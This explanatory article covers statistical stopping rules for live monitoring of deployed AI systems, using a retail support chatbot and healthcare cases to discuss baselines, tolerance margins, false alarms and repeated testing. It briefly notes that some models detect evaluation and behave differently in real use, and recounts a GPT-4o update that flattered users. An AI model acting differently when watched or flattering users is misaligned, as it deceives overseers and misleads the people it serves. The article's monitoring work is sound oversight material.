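# Stopping rules and pause criteria in live monitoring of deployed AI systems

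## What live monitoring is and what a stopping rule adds

Live monitoring means measuring an AI system while people are using it. The organisation that runs a chatbot, a diagnostic tool or a software agent measures its behaviour, compares the results with a record from a time when it worked acceptably, and decides whether to keep it running. A stopping rule settles part of that decision before the data arrive by specifying which observations end or suspend operation. Without one, staff have to work out what a bad reading means after they have seen it, often with customers waiting and a new release to defend.

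### What operators watch, and why testing before release is not enough

For example, a retailer has a customer-support assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue small refunds. Reviewers read a sample of conversations and count the errors. Automatic filters flag harmful outputs such as abuse or dangerous advice. Unauthorised actions, such as refunds above the permitted limit, appear in the assistant's tool logs. Customers also send complaints.

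These readings arrive at different speeds. A forbidden refund can appear in a log within seconds, but an error is counted only after a reviewer has judged the conversation. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to respond when a deployed model's accuracy declines, handles this with two clocks. Measures that depend on knowing the correct answer lag by the time it takes to get the answers, while measures based only on the inputs are current. Complaints usually take longer still, and they come only from customers who noticed the error and wrote in.

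Developers test their systems before release, but they cannot learn everything they would like to know that way. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most tests take place in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. The same model can respond differently to the same input. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

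An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows how a fault can get through pre-release testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users in a comparison test seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, after monitoring early use and user feedback, the company had concluded that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations.

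Faults can also enter after release, through the infrastructure that serves the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded the answers of its model Claude between August and early September 2025. Users noticed the problem first. According to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic's evaluations missed it partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic reported that several product changes also lowered the quality of Claude Code, its programming tool, in spring 2026, and that neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problem at first.

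In both episodes, though, live monitoring was only a partial success, because Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Some customers complain every week, so an operator who doesn't know how much complaint is ordinary will either dismiss a real rise or react to a meaningless one.

Better testing can narrow the gap. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for deciding when a developer has tested enough. The method puts an upper limit on the "missing mass", the total probability of failures that tests have not yet found, and lets testing end once that limit falls below a chosen threshold. This guarantee covers only the system as tested and the kind of inputs the testers drew, so a retailer that changes its returns policy in November can no longer rely on it.

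### Alert, pause, rollback and withdrawal

An operator who sees a bad reading can respond in several ways, which differ mainly in what users still receive. An alert notifies a person while the system keeps running. A pause suspends all or part of the system's operation, is meant to be reviewed and may be lifted. Developers also pause training or internal use, which customers may never notice. A rollback returns an earlier version to service, so users still have a product. Permanent withdrawal takes the system out of service with no plan to bring it back.

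Sadeghian and colleagues define two of these precisely. An alert logs the event and starts a second round of monitoring while the current model continues to serve. A rollback discards the new model, restores the old one and starts a monitored hold that bars retraining except in an emergency. If corrupted input data caused the rollback, retraining is barred even in an emergency, and the hold lasts until the data are clean again or a time limit runs out.

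The team assigns a penalty to each response, with an alert counting for a twentieth as much as retraining and a rollback for a fifth as much. It penalizes alerts because endless escalation would otherwise look harmless. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for a single wrong prediction, removing the trial stage for new models, and with it any chance of a rollback, improved the net result on 11 of 13 data streams. However, the experiments give every wrong prediction the same weight, which poorly represents an assistant whose errors could range from misstating a delivery date to disclosing a home address.

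A rollback works only if the new version introduced the fault and the old one was sound, as was the case for OpenAI in April 2025. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. If the flaw was there from the beginning, a rollback does not help, and the operator must suspend the affected function or repair it in place. A developer also cannot fully withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because others hold copies. A participant in NIST's workshops called such models "impossible to retract".

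### A boundary on a rate, or a single event

Suppose the retailer's reviewers audit 500 randomly chosen conversations a day. In the first 14 days, they find a serious error in 70 of the 7,000 conversations, a rate of 1%. A serious error is an answer that misinforms a customer about money or rights. The retailer considers a rate of 2% intolerable.

At a rate of 1%, about five serious errors occur on an ordinary day. If the rule stopped the assistant whenever one occurred, the assistant would run for a full day without being stopped only about once in 150 days. For faults of this sort, the stopping rule has to be a statistical boundary. The retailer counts the errors, and the rule applies when the count reaches a value chosen in advance, called the stop boundary.

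Other faults, called trigger events, should lead to a pause the first time they happen, without a statistical test. If the assistant opens one customer's account and sends her address to another customer, nobody should wait to learn how often this happens. The first case already proves that a safeguard has failed, and each further case would harm someone.

An operator who writes only one of these rules will miss some failures. A list of trigger events would probably have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o, because the problem was a pattern across many replies, and no single flattering reply is reason to shut down a service. The leaked address would not trigger a boundary on the daily error rate, because it would count as only one error among five or six.

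### False alarms and missed faults

A hypothesis test assumes that nothing has gone wrong and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose that hospitals monitor predictive models this way. Their test assumes that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerated amount since release, and checks for evidence that it has fallen further.

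The test can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the count crosses the stop boundary although the system has not become worse. A missed fault occurs when the system has become worse but the count stays below the boundary. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm that the operator accepts when setting up the test. Power is the chance that the test raises the alarm when a fault of a given size is present.

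Suppose the retailer stops the assistant on any day with ten or more serious errors among the 500 audited conversations. If the true rate is still 1%, and errors in different conversations are independent, this rule causes a false alarm on about 3% of days. If the rate has doubled to 2%, the rule stops the assistant on about 54% of days, so a day's audit misses the fault almost half the time. Lowering the threshold to eight errors raises the chance of catching the fault on a given day to 78%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 13% of days.

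More data make it easier to avoid false alarms while still catching a real increase in errors. Over a week, the reviewers read 3,500 conversations and expect 35 serious errors at the old rate or 70 at the doubled rate. With a boundary of 50 for the whole week, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% and the chance of missing the doubled rate is about 0.5%. But a faulty assistant may then serve the retailer's customers for seven days before anyone acts.

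The significance level limits the false alarm rate on normal days, which is different from the chance that a given alarm is false. If the assistant runs at the doubled rate on one day in a hundred and at the normal rate on the rest, then with the daily boundary of ten, a thousand days would produce about 31 alarms on normal days and five on faulty ones. About six in seven alarms would be false, even though the false alarm rate on any normal day is only 3%, because normal days far outnumber faulty ones. Testing every day also makes at least one false alarm increasingly likely as the weeks pass.

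### Where stopping rules come from

Factories were the first to use stopping rules. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, who worked for the Bell telephone companies, drew control charts, which plotted measurements from a production line over time between two limits. When a point fell outside the limits, engineers looked for a cause. During the Second World War Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, showed how inspectors of military supplies could examine items one at a time and stop once they had enough evidence, which on average took fewer items than a sample of fixed size. Medical researchers adopted stopping rules for clinical trials because continuing after one treatment has proved worse harms the patients who receive it. Committees independent of the sponsor often review the results as they accumulate. Software companies use canary releases, in which they send a small share of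 their traffic to a new version and then widen or reverse the release depending on how it performs. Inspections and clinical trials end with a verdict on a batch or a treatment, but a deployed AI system, like a production line, has no such natural end.

### What practitioners say is missing

The methods are old, but there is evidence that many operators of AI systems do not use them. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release, and they describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive.

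NIST looked at a wider field. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 members of a larger consortium. (The report, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, gives the total as over 250, which is more than these figures add up to.) Staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. Rao and colleagues arrived at six categories of monitoring. For the retailer's assistant they might cover readings like these:

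| Category | Question | Possible reading for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of audited conversations with a serious error |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | How many customers give up and ask for a person |
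| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to trick the assistant into a refund |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Conversations kept longer than the law permits |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers fare worse than others |

The report lists difficulties that practitioners described and doesn't recommend thresholds. Its quotations are near-verbatim, taken from notes. Nobody counted how many organisations have a stopping rule, so the report is evidence of what practitioners feel they lack, but not of how common that lack is. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance and complained that they had no standards to measure their own monitoring against. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others wanted to know who could act on a finding, how often to look, and whether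 "continuous" monitoring really meant continuous.

They also called for "deviation thresholds", values at which a departure from normal performance would trigger a review or a correction. Setting such a threshold requires a baseline for normal performance, and one participant asked whether anybody had established one.

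## Baseline data and the amount of worsening that can be tolerated

A baseline is the record of how a system behaves when it is working acceptably, and an operator compares every later reading with it. The retailer's 1% error rate is the main part of its baseline, but anyone who wants to repeat the measurement in six months also has to know what the reviewers counted, whose conversations they read, on which days, and which version of the assistant was running.

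### What a baseline has to record

The retailer measures the share of audited conversations with a serious error. Reviewers need examples of serious errors as well as the definition, or they will disagree about whether "your refund should arrive this week" counts when the refund takes nine days. If stricter reviewers replace half the team in March, the measured error rate will rise even though the assistant has not changed. The retailer can check for this by giving the new reviewers some conversations from the baseline period and comparing their verdicts with the original ones.

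The population a baseline describes matters just as much. Because the reviewers sampled at random, the 1% describes all customers, not just those who complained. Hospitals sometimes use a baseline from a different population. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a physician-scientist at a large academic health system describes putting a tool into use and later checking whether its overall performance matches the originally published figures. If those figures come from other hospitals' patients, the tool's performance may have differed from them from the first day.

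A version record has to include the assistant's system prompt, the policy documents it looks up, its filters and its tools as well as the model's name, because these also affect its answers. An operator who rents a model from another company does not fully control it. In *Trust but verify*, a talk about language models at Stanford Health Care, Keyes (2025) points out that outside developers update and retire their models on their own schedule. His team therefore keeps clinician-labelled test sets and runs them whenever a new model comes out.

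PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, requires this record before a model's results can be displayed in clinical use. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), each model must have a versioned label that gives its intended use, eligible patients, known failure modes, performance overall and by subgroup, and date of last revalidation. The platform also logs the model version with every output. Each model first goes through a silent phase, in which it processes real cases but clinicians do not see the results. This gives the hospital a baseline from its own patients, but the baseline does not capture how clinicians' behavior may change once they can see the output.

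### Three ways to spoil the comparison

The first weeks after a launch can make a poor baseline because usage is unusual then. Curious customers try the assistant out, some people try to break it, and customers with complicated problems may still prefer the phone. The people who work with a system also change their habits. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, introduced a tool called AI Consult that shows clinicians a red warning when it finds a serious problem with their decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians often did not act on red warnings, although Penda's own review found the warnings generally good, and that Penda coached clinicians individually. One measure was the share of visits that ended with a warning still red. A baseline for this measure from before the coaching would have been too lenient, since the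 gains from coaching could have masked a later fault in the tool.

A baseline can also already contain a fault. Suppose the assistant has quoted an outdated returns period since launch, and this accounts for 30 of the 70 serious errors. The retailer would then treat the defect as normal, and a rule triggered only by change would never detect it. Reading the 70 errors individually would probably reveal it, because 30 customers received the same wrong number of days. A fixed upper limit also helps, because the retailer cannot tolerate 2% whatever the baseline was.

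Some operators compare each week with the few weeks before it to keep the baseline current, but this comparison can miss a slow decline. If the error rate climbs by 0.05 percentage points a week, it doubles from 1% to 2% in 20 weeks. But each week is only 0.125 points worse than the average of the previous four. That is about four extra errors in 3,500 conversations, which is less than the six to eight errors by which the weekly count typically varies by chance. Against a fixed baseline, the retailer would find 35 extra errors in week 20.

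A fixed baseline can become outdated as customers and products change, and two weeks of data from spring may be a poor guide to December. A reasonable compromise is to keep the baseline fixed until someone decides to replace it, for example after a repair, and records the date and reason. The PACS-AI labels come with update criteria that somebody has to specify in advance.

### How uncertain the measured rate is

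The retailer's 70 errors in 7,000 conversations are a sample, and another fortnight with the same assistant would have produced a slightly different error rate. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 7,000), or about 0.12 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed 1%, from roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. If the retailer repeated the fortnight many times under the same conditions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

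On a day with 500 audited conversations, that range means four to six expected errors. A stop boundary that treats 1% as exact will cause more false alarms than planned if the true rate is 1.2%. A shorter baseline of two days, with ten errors in 1,000 audited conversations, would give a much wider interval, from about 0.4% to 1.6%. Halving the width of the present interval would take four times the data, or eight weeks of audits, and the retailer may well change the assistant before then.

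The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. If one faulty policy page causes twenty errors on the same afternoon, the true uncertainty is larger. The interval also doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. If they miss one serious error in five, the real rate is about 1.25%. This has little effect on comparisons over time if they keep missing the same share, but it matters for any absolute limit.

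For some harms the baseline count is zero. Suppose the assistant never disclosed one customer's data to another in the 7,000 conversations. The true rate could still be above zero, but the retailer can calculate how high it could be before seeing no disclosures would be surprising. If each conversation has a probability p of a disclosure, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here the upper 95% limit on the disclosure rate is 3/7,000, or about 0.04%.

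If the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day, a rate at that limit of 0.04% would mean eight or nine disclosures daily. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding a case, which would take 600 days at 500 a day. The audit is therefore too small to show that a severe harm is rare enough. The retailer has to search its logs automatically for such cases and treat any it finds as a trigger event.

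### Deciding how much worse is too much

The tolerance margin is how much worse than the baseline the system may become before its operation is unacceptable. With a baseline of 1% and a limit of 2%, the retailer's margin is one percentage point. The retailer can measure the baseline but has to set the margin by judging harm and cost, because data about the assistant cannot show how much worsening is acceptable.

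The retailer can still give reasons for its margin. At 20,000 conversations a day, an increase of one percentage point means the assistant misinforms 200 more customers daily. If most of them notice when a refund fails to arrive, and a phone call puts it right, the damage is mostly lost time. If the assistant gives them the wrong deadline for returning a faulty product, some will lose money they were owed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, has hospital staff judge the severity of a problem by its scale, persistence and clinical impact. Persistence matters to the retailer too, because a one-point increase affects 200 people if it is caught in a day but 6,000 if it lasts a month. An operator that is slow to find faults therefore has reason to tolerate less.

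Pausing the assistant can also harm customers, depending on what they get instead. Suppose the retailer's phone agents misinform 1.5% of callers. Pausing an assistant whose error rate has risen to 1.3% would then send customers to a service that makes more errors and has a longer queue. But the retailer's 2% limit would let the assistant keep running at 1.9%, which is worse than the phone line. The retailer could defend that limit only by arguing that shorter waits are worth some extra errors. Drug researchers make a similar judgment when they test whether a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. They set the largest acceptable difference before the trial, and it has to be smaller than the established drug's advantage over a placebo, because otherwise a useless treatment could pass.

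Copying a number from elsewhere does not settle this argument. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* suggests, as an example, an alert when accuracy differs between subgroups by more than 10%, which may suit some diagnostic tools. But if the retailer read 10% as ten percentage points, errors for one group of customers could rise from 1% to almost 11% without an alert.

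A written margin also prevents a common confusion between "significantly worse" and "unacceptably worse". With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose an automatic grader reads a million conversations in the baseline month and another million in a later month, and finds error rates of 1.00% and 1.05%. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons, so the assistant has almost certainly become worse, but its error rate is still far below a limit of 2%.

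Treating a statistically insignificant change as acceptable is more dangerous than treating every significant change as unacceptable. Eight errors in 500 conversations is not significantly more than the expected five, but the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.7% to 3.1%, so the rate may be well above the tolerated limit.

The margin should therefore be part of the test, as it is in the one that Dolin and colleagues propose for hospitals. Under such a test, the system keeps running until the data show that it is unacceptable. An operator who fears the harm more than the interruption could instead keep the system running only if regular evidence shows that the error rate is below 2%. The retailer could not show this daily, because even an ordinary day with five errors in 500 has an upper confidence limit of about 2.3%. It could show it weekly, since 35 errors in 3,500 give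 an upper limit of about 1.4%.

### When people act on the predictions

In the examples so far, reviewers could count the errors no matter how people responded to them. But many systems make predictions that people act on, and those actions change the outcomes that would have shown whether the predictions were right. If the retailer's staff phone every customer the assistant suspects of fraud, and the calls deter most of the fraudsters, many of the assistant's correct suspicions will look false.

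Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, examined this problem with an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the clinician either schedules a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge or sends the patient home without one. The usual measures of accuracy here are the positive predictive value (the share of patients predicted to return who do) and the negative predictive value (the share of patients predicted not to return who don't).

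If clinicians give follow-up appointments to patients at high risk, and the appointments work, fewer of those patients return and the positive predictive value looks too low. Comparing only patients who received the same treatment doesn't solve the problem, because clinicians don't assign treatment at random. When the algorithm works, the patients who go home without an appointment are mostly those who can safely do without one. The negative predictive value among them then looks better than it would for patients in general, which can delay the discovery of a real decline.

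The researchers compared six monitoring procedures, one for each combination of three criteria and two data sources. The first criterion requires the average predictive values to stay above set limits. The second is stricter and requires this within each of several named subgroups. The third and strictest requires that the algorithm's predicted risks not be overconfident by more than a small tolerance for any kind of patient. The data come either from ordinary practice, where clinicians decide freely, or from patients assigned treatment at random with known probabilities.

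For the two criteria that use predictive values, the procedures correct the bias by giving more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unlikely for them. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. With data from ordinary practice, the hospital must also assume that its records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

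| Criterion | Ordinary practice | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Needs a preliminary phase to learn how clinicians choose; both assumptions | Needs some chance of each treatment |
| Predictive values by subgroup | Same as above, plus a limit for each subgroup | Needs some chance of each treatment, plus a limit for each subgroup |
| No overconfident risks | No preliminary phase; assumes complete records | Neither assumption |

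The hospital has to collect the baseline of users' behaviour in a preliminary phase after release, when clinicians already see the predictions. A more accurate algorithm makes the first assumption harder to satisfy, because it becomes more likely that some kinds of patient always receive the same treatment.

Feng and colleagues tested the procedures on simulated patients whose characteristics suddenly changed in their relation to outcomes at the 500th time point of each run. The twelve settings varied which treatment group the change affected, whether risks moved by 10 or 20 percentage points, and whether the change affected all patients, a subgroup that the monitors were tracking, or one whose definition in the monitors was wrong. Every procedure tolerated a worsening of 2% and had a false alarm rate of 10% over 4,000 time points.

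A seventh, naive procedure, which did not correct for the clinicians' reactions, performed inconsistently. It raised the alarm fastest when the change affected all patients, but this was partly because the measured positive predictive value had already dropped substantially when clinicians began using the algorithm. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the procedures that corrected for the clinicians' reactions, those that checked for overconfident risk predictions were consistently the most likely to detect the change, and their advantage was largest when the change was small or affected few patients. Second place alternated between the average and subgroup criteria. Random assignment, which a hospital would find hard to justify and organise, sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments and slowed it down when the change affected those without.

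For this case, the researchers consider the overconfidence check with data from ordinary practice a reasonable choice. One drawback is that clinicians would find the new statistic harder to interpret than a predictive value, which they already know. Another is that an alarm may mean the algorithm's predicted risks were badly calibrated from the start. The ranking comes from one simulated algorithm with simulated clinicians who follow its advice closely, so it is better evidence that the choice of measure matters than that this measure would perform best in a real hospital.

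### Measures and responses at Stanford

Stanford Health Care has tried to tie each measure to an action. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework with three parts. System integrity covers uptime, runtime errors and the side effects of changes elsewhere in the hospital's computer systems. Performance covers whether the AI system stays accurate as medical practice changes, and impact covers whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each system has a monitoring plan that specifies the metrics, when staff review them, who must act when they change, and what that person should do. The results inform decisions about which systems to update, modify or decommission.

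In his talk, Keyes gives examples from ChatEHR, a tool that more than 4,000 clinicians had used to query patients' records. One related system recommends whether a patient should see a specialist and cites evidence from the record. A clinician accepts or rejects each recommendation, and the hospital tracks how often clinicians disagree with the system. If disagreement becomes more frequent, the data science team looks for a cause, such as a change in how doctors write their notes, and may adjust the prompt.

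Another measure is the hallucination rate, the share of claims in the model's text that the patient's record does not support. Software splits each text into individual claims, and a second model checks each one against the clinical notes. In the August report, GPT-4o mini had a much higher rate than the other two models in use, and the team recommended retiring it.

These examples clearly link a measure to a response, but they are not yet stopping rules. Keyes and colleagues treat a rising rate as the signal but don't say how large a rise would be too large. The case against GPT-4o mini relied on comparing it with better models that were already available, so a hospital with only one model would have needed a tolerance margin to reach a decision. Keyes and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring is costly for hospitals with few resources, and that parts of a large organisation may define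 success differently.

### When the right answer arrives late or never

A label is the correct answer that an operator checks a system's output against. Labels for the readmission algorithm take 30 days to arrive, so a fault affects a month of patients before the first complete results come in. Many of the retailer's conversations never get a label because nobody reviews them. The US Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that checking models against outcomes such as death or readmission takes considerable time and expertise, and that most health systems lack the staff or funds to do it comprehensively.

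Operators therefore use proxies, which are quicker or cheaper measures that they expect to move with the error rate. Some compare current inputs with baseline inputs, such as the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of a feature has moved. But inputs can change harmlessly, as when customers ask about gift wrapping in December. More seriously, errors can rise while the index stays flat. If the retailer shortens its returns period and forgets to update the assistant, customers will ask the same questions as before and receive wrong answers. This is a good reason to test separately for changes in the data and declines in performance, as Dolin and colleagues do.

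Users' behaviour is a second source of proxies. Stanford's disagreement rate is convenient because clinicians produce it as part of their normal work, but it could also fall if busy clinicians came to accept recommendations without checking them. A proxy may also be wrong from the outset for some people. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, describes a widely used algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. It underestimated the risk for Black patients because systemic barriers had limited spending on their care.

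An automatic grader can judge far more conversations than human reviewers can, but its mistakes make changes in the true error rate harder to see. Suppose the retailer's grader catches 80% of serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. At a true error rate of 1%, it flags about 1.8% of conversations. If the true rate doubles to 2%, it flags about 2.6%, an increase of less than half. An update to the grader could cause the same increase with no change in the assistant. The grader's version therefore belongs in the baseline record, and human reviewers need to keep reading a random sample of conversations to check that its judgments still match theirs.

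Another approach uses disagreement between models. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for software that looks for brain bleeds on scans. They trained five more models with different designs for the same task and measured how many agreed with the main model on each scan. Low agreement prompts the radiologist to look again. The method doesn't need access to the main model's internals, which matters for commercial products.

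On a dataset of nearly 3,000 imaging studies, the warnings improved accuracy whenever the main model predicted a bleed. When it predicted none, the benefit depended on how common bleeds were. In patient groups where bleeds were rare, the model was already right most of the time, and false alarms often outweighed the gains. The monitor typically failed on scans that radiologists also find hard, such as those with extremely subtle bleeds. Training the five models also required labelled scans, so the method moves labelling to an earlier stage rather than removing it.

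Fang and colleagues designed their monitor to warn about single scans. To get a stopping rule, an operator would have to compare the amount of disagreement in a batch of cases with a baseline. Disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring (D3M) does this. It measures how far alternative models that also fit the training data can disagree with the deployed model on cases from the good period, and raises an alarm when disagreement on new cases is unusually high compared with that baseline. Input changes that leave the models in agreement should cause no alarm. Such methods cannot detect mistakes that all the models share. If five assistants had all learned the retailer's old returns policy, they would agree on the wrong deadline and the monitor would raise no alarm.

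### Declines that an average conceals

Suppose a tenth of the retailer's customers write in Spanish, and an update raises the serious error rate for them from 1% to 4%, twice the rate the retailer calls intolerable. The overall rate rises only to 1.3%, which is below the limit of 2%, so the weekly boundary of 50 errors would miss the problem in about three weeks out of four.

A separate count of serious errors in Spanish conversations would catch the change much sooner. Reviewers read about 350 of these conversations a week and would normally expect three or four serious errors, but at the new rate they would expect 14. If the retailer set a boundary of ten for this group alone, it would have about a 90% chance of detecting the change in any given week and would have a false alarm roughly once every 300 weeks.

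The baseline is the difficulty, because the original fortnight contained only about 700 Spanish conversations. If seven of them had a serious error, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.4% to 2.1%, so the retailer can't be sure that the group was within the limit to begin with. It could ask reviewers to read extra Spanish conversations, and then give those conversations less weight in the overall average. Feng and colleagues note that collecting enough data to set a limit for each subgroup may delay a system's release. Each added group also increases the chance of a false alarm.

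Counting groups separately helps only with the groups that someone thought to name. In the readmission study, the power of the subgroup procedures depended on how much the named groups overlapped with the patients whose predictions had become worse. The retailer might track languages and miss a fault that affects customers who paid with gift cards. Dolin and colleagues list identifying affected subgroups as an open problem with their approach. A monitor may also work less well for some people. The brain-bleed monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race. Its developers attribute this to groups that were scarce in the training data or to differences between the training and test populations.

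## Why repeated unplanned significance tests mislead

A test with a 5% significance level causes a false alarm 5% of the time if the operator uses it once. If the retailer's staff run the same test every morning and pause the assistant at the first significant result, the calculation is still correct on any given morning. But the chance that they eventually pause a sound assistant is well above 5%, because each test is another chance of a false alarm.

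### How a second look adds false alarms

In statistics, a look is an occasion when someone tests the data accumulated so far and could act on the result. Suppose the retailer tests after one week whether the error rate differs from the baseline, and tests again after two weeks using all the conversations so far. Imagine 1,000 such two-week periods in which the assistant has not changed. By chance, about 50 of them show a significant difference after one week and about 50 after two weeks, but only 17 are significant at both looks.

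The retailer would have 50 false alarms if it tested only at the end of each fortnight, but 83 if it paused at the first significant result. The extra 33 come from fortnights in which the result is significant in the first week but would no longer have been significant by the end of the second. Pausing prevents the retailer from collecting the data that would have corrected the mistake.

*How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) explains the same problem in A/B tests, which show two versions of a website to different visitors and compare the results. For example, two versions that don't really differ might show a significant difference after 200 observations and an insignificant one after 500. An experimenter who stops at 200 will report a discovery, while one who waits until 500 will correctly report no difference. Stopping as soon as a result is significant never turns a significant final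 result into an insignificant one, so when there is no real difference it can only add false alarms.

### How quickly false alarms accumulate

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated testing raises the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test when the tests are equally spaced and each uses all the data so far. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, gives their results for 10 to 100 tests, and *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives those for 5 and 1,000.

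| Looks | False alarms, normally distributed measurements | False alarms, yes-or-no results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.2% | |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | |

The yes-or-no figures are lower because they come from testing after every result, when the true rate is 50%. Five identical results in a row are not significant at the 5% level, so the first five looks cannot cause an alarm. The retailer adds 500 conversations between looks, so the middle column describes its case more closely.

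Other calculations agree with these figures. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated 10,000 trials of two equally good treatments and found a false alarm rate of about 14% with five unadjusted analyses. Miller gives 26.1% for testing after each of 150 yes-or-no results. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a Statistics in Seattle blog post, reproduces the 1969 calculation by simulation and gets about 26% for the same case.

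In the middle column, each doubling of the number of looks adds about five percentage points to the chance of a false alarm. When the data double, half of them are new, so the test has a partly new chance of producing a false alarm. The increase per doubling eventually shrinks, but the total keeps rising. According to a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between a measured average and its true value, counted in standard errors, will eventually exceed any fixed limit. An operator who tests for long enough at a constant significance level is therefore certain to get a false alarm.

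False alarms accumulate even faster when each test uses only new data. The retailer's daily boundary of ten errors causes a false alarm on 3% of days. Because each day's conversations are new, the tests are independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 61%.

Johari and colleagues (2017) alerted companies that test their websites to what they called the peeking problem. *Peeking at A/B tests*, a blog post about their work, reports that continuous monitoring of 10,000 observations can multiply the false alarm rate by five to ten. McPherson had explained the same problem to doctors in 1974, in a two-page article with a table showing that ten looks at the data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look would bring it back to 5%. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis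 of trial data*, say that such adjustments became routine only after American and European drug regulators endorsed them in 1998.

### Watching the data without acting on them

The retailer's staff can watch the error count all day without causing false alarms, provided that they do not pause the assistant because of an unadjusted test. Miller likewise advises that peeking is fine for anyone who can refrain from stopping the experiment early.

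This restraint can be difficult in practice. Skovlund describes cancer trials in which the participating doctors could see the interim results. Some doctors stopped enrolling patients because they believed one treatment was better, although the difference was not yet significant, and many trials ended prematurely. Similarly, a reviewer at the retailer who knows that today's count is nine could judge the next borderline conversation more leniently to avoid a pause, or more strictly to cause one. The retailer can prevent this by hiding the running total from its reviewers.

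### More measures, longer waits and convenient comparisons

Testing many measures once has a similar effect to testing one measure many times. If c independent tests each have a false alarm rate of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ᶜ. *Experimentwise Error Rate*, a short statistical reference page, gives this as 22.6% for five tests at 5%. For 20 tests it is 64%. Related measures, such as complaints and requests for a human agent, tend to rise and fall together, which usually makes the chance smaller. Whether or not the tests are independent, the chance can never exceed c times α.

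The retailer could easily run 20 tests by dividing its customers by language, device, payment method and type of product. Shaffer, in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, traces this problem to the French mathematician Cournot, who pointed out in 1843 that there is no limit to the number of features that can be used to divide a population. If an analyst reports that errors have risen significantly among customers using gift cards, a manager cannot judge the result without knowing how many other groups the analyst examined.

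An operator can also make the opposite mistake by collecting more data until an alarm disappears. Suppose the assistant's error rate has doubled to 2% and the daily count reaches the boundary of ten. A manager who doesn't want to pause asks for another day's audit before deciding. At the doubled rate, the count falls below ten on 46% of days, so almost half of these correct alarms would seem to clear by the next day. If the manager waits up to five days, the chance of seeing at least one count below ten is about 95%. Retesting a repair until it passes has the same flaw.

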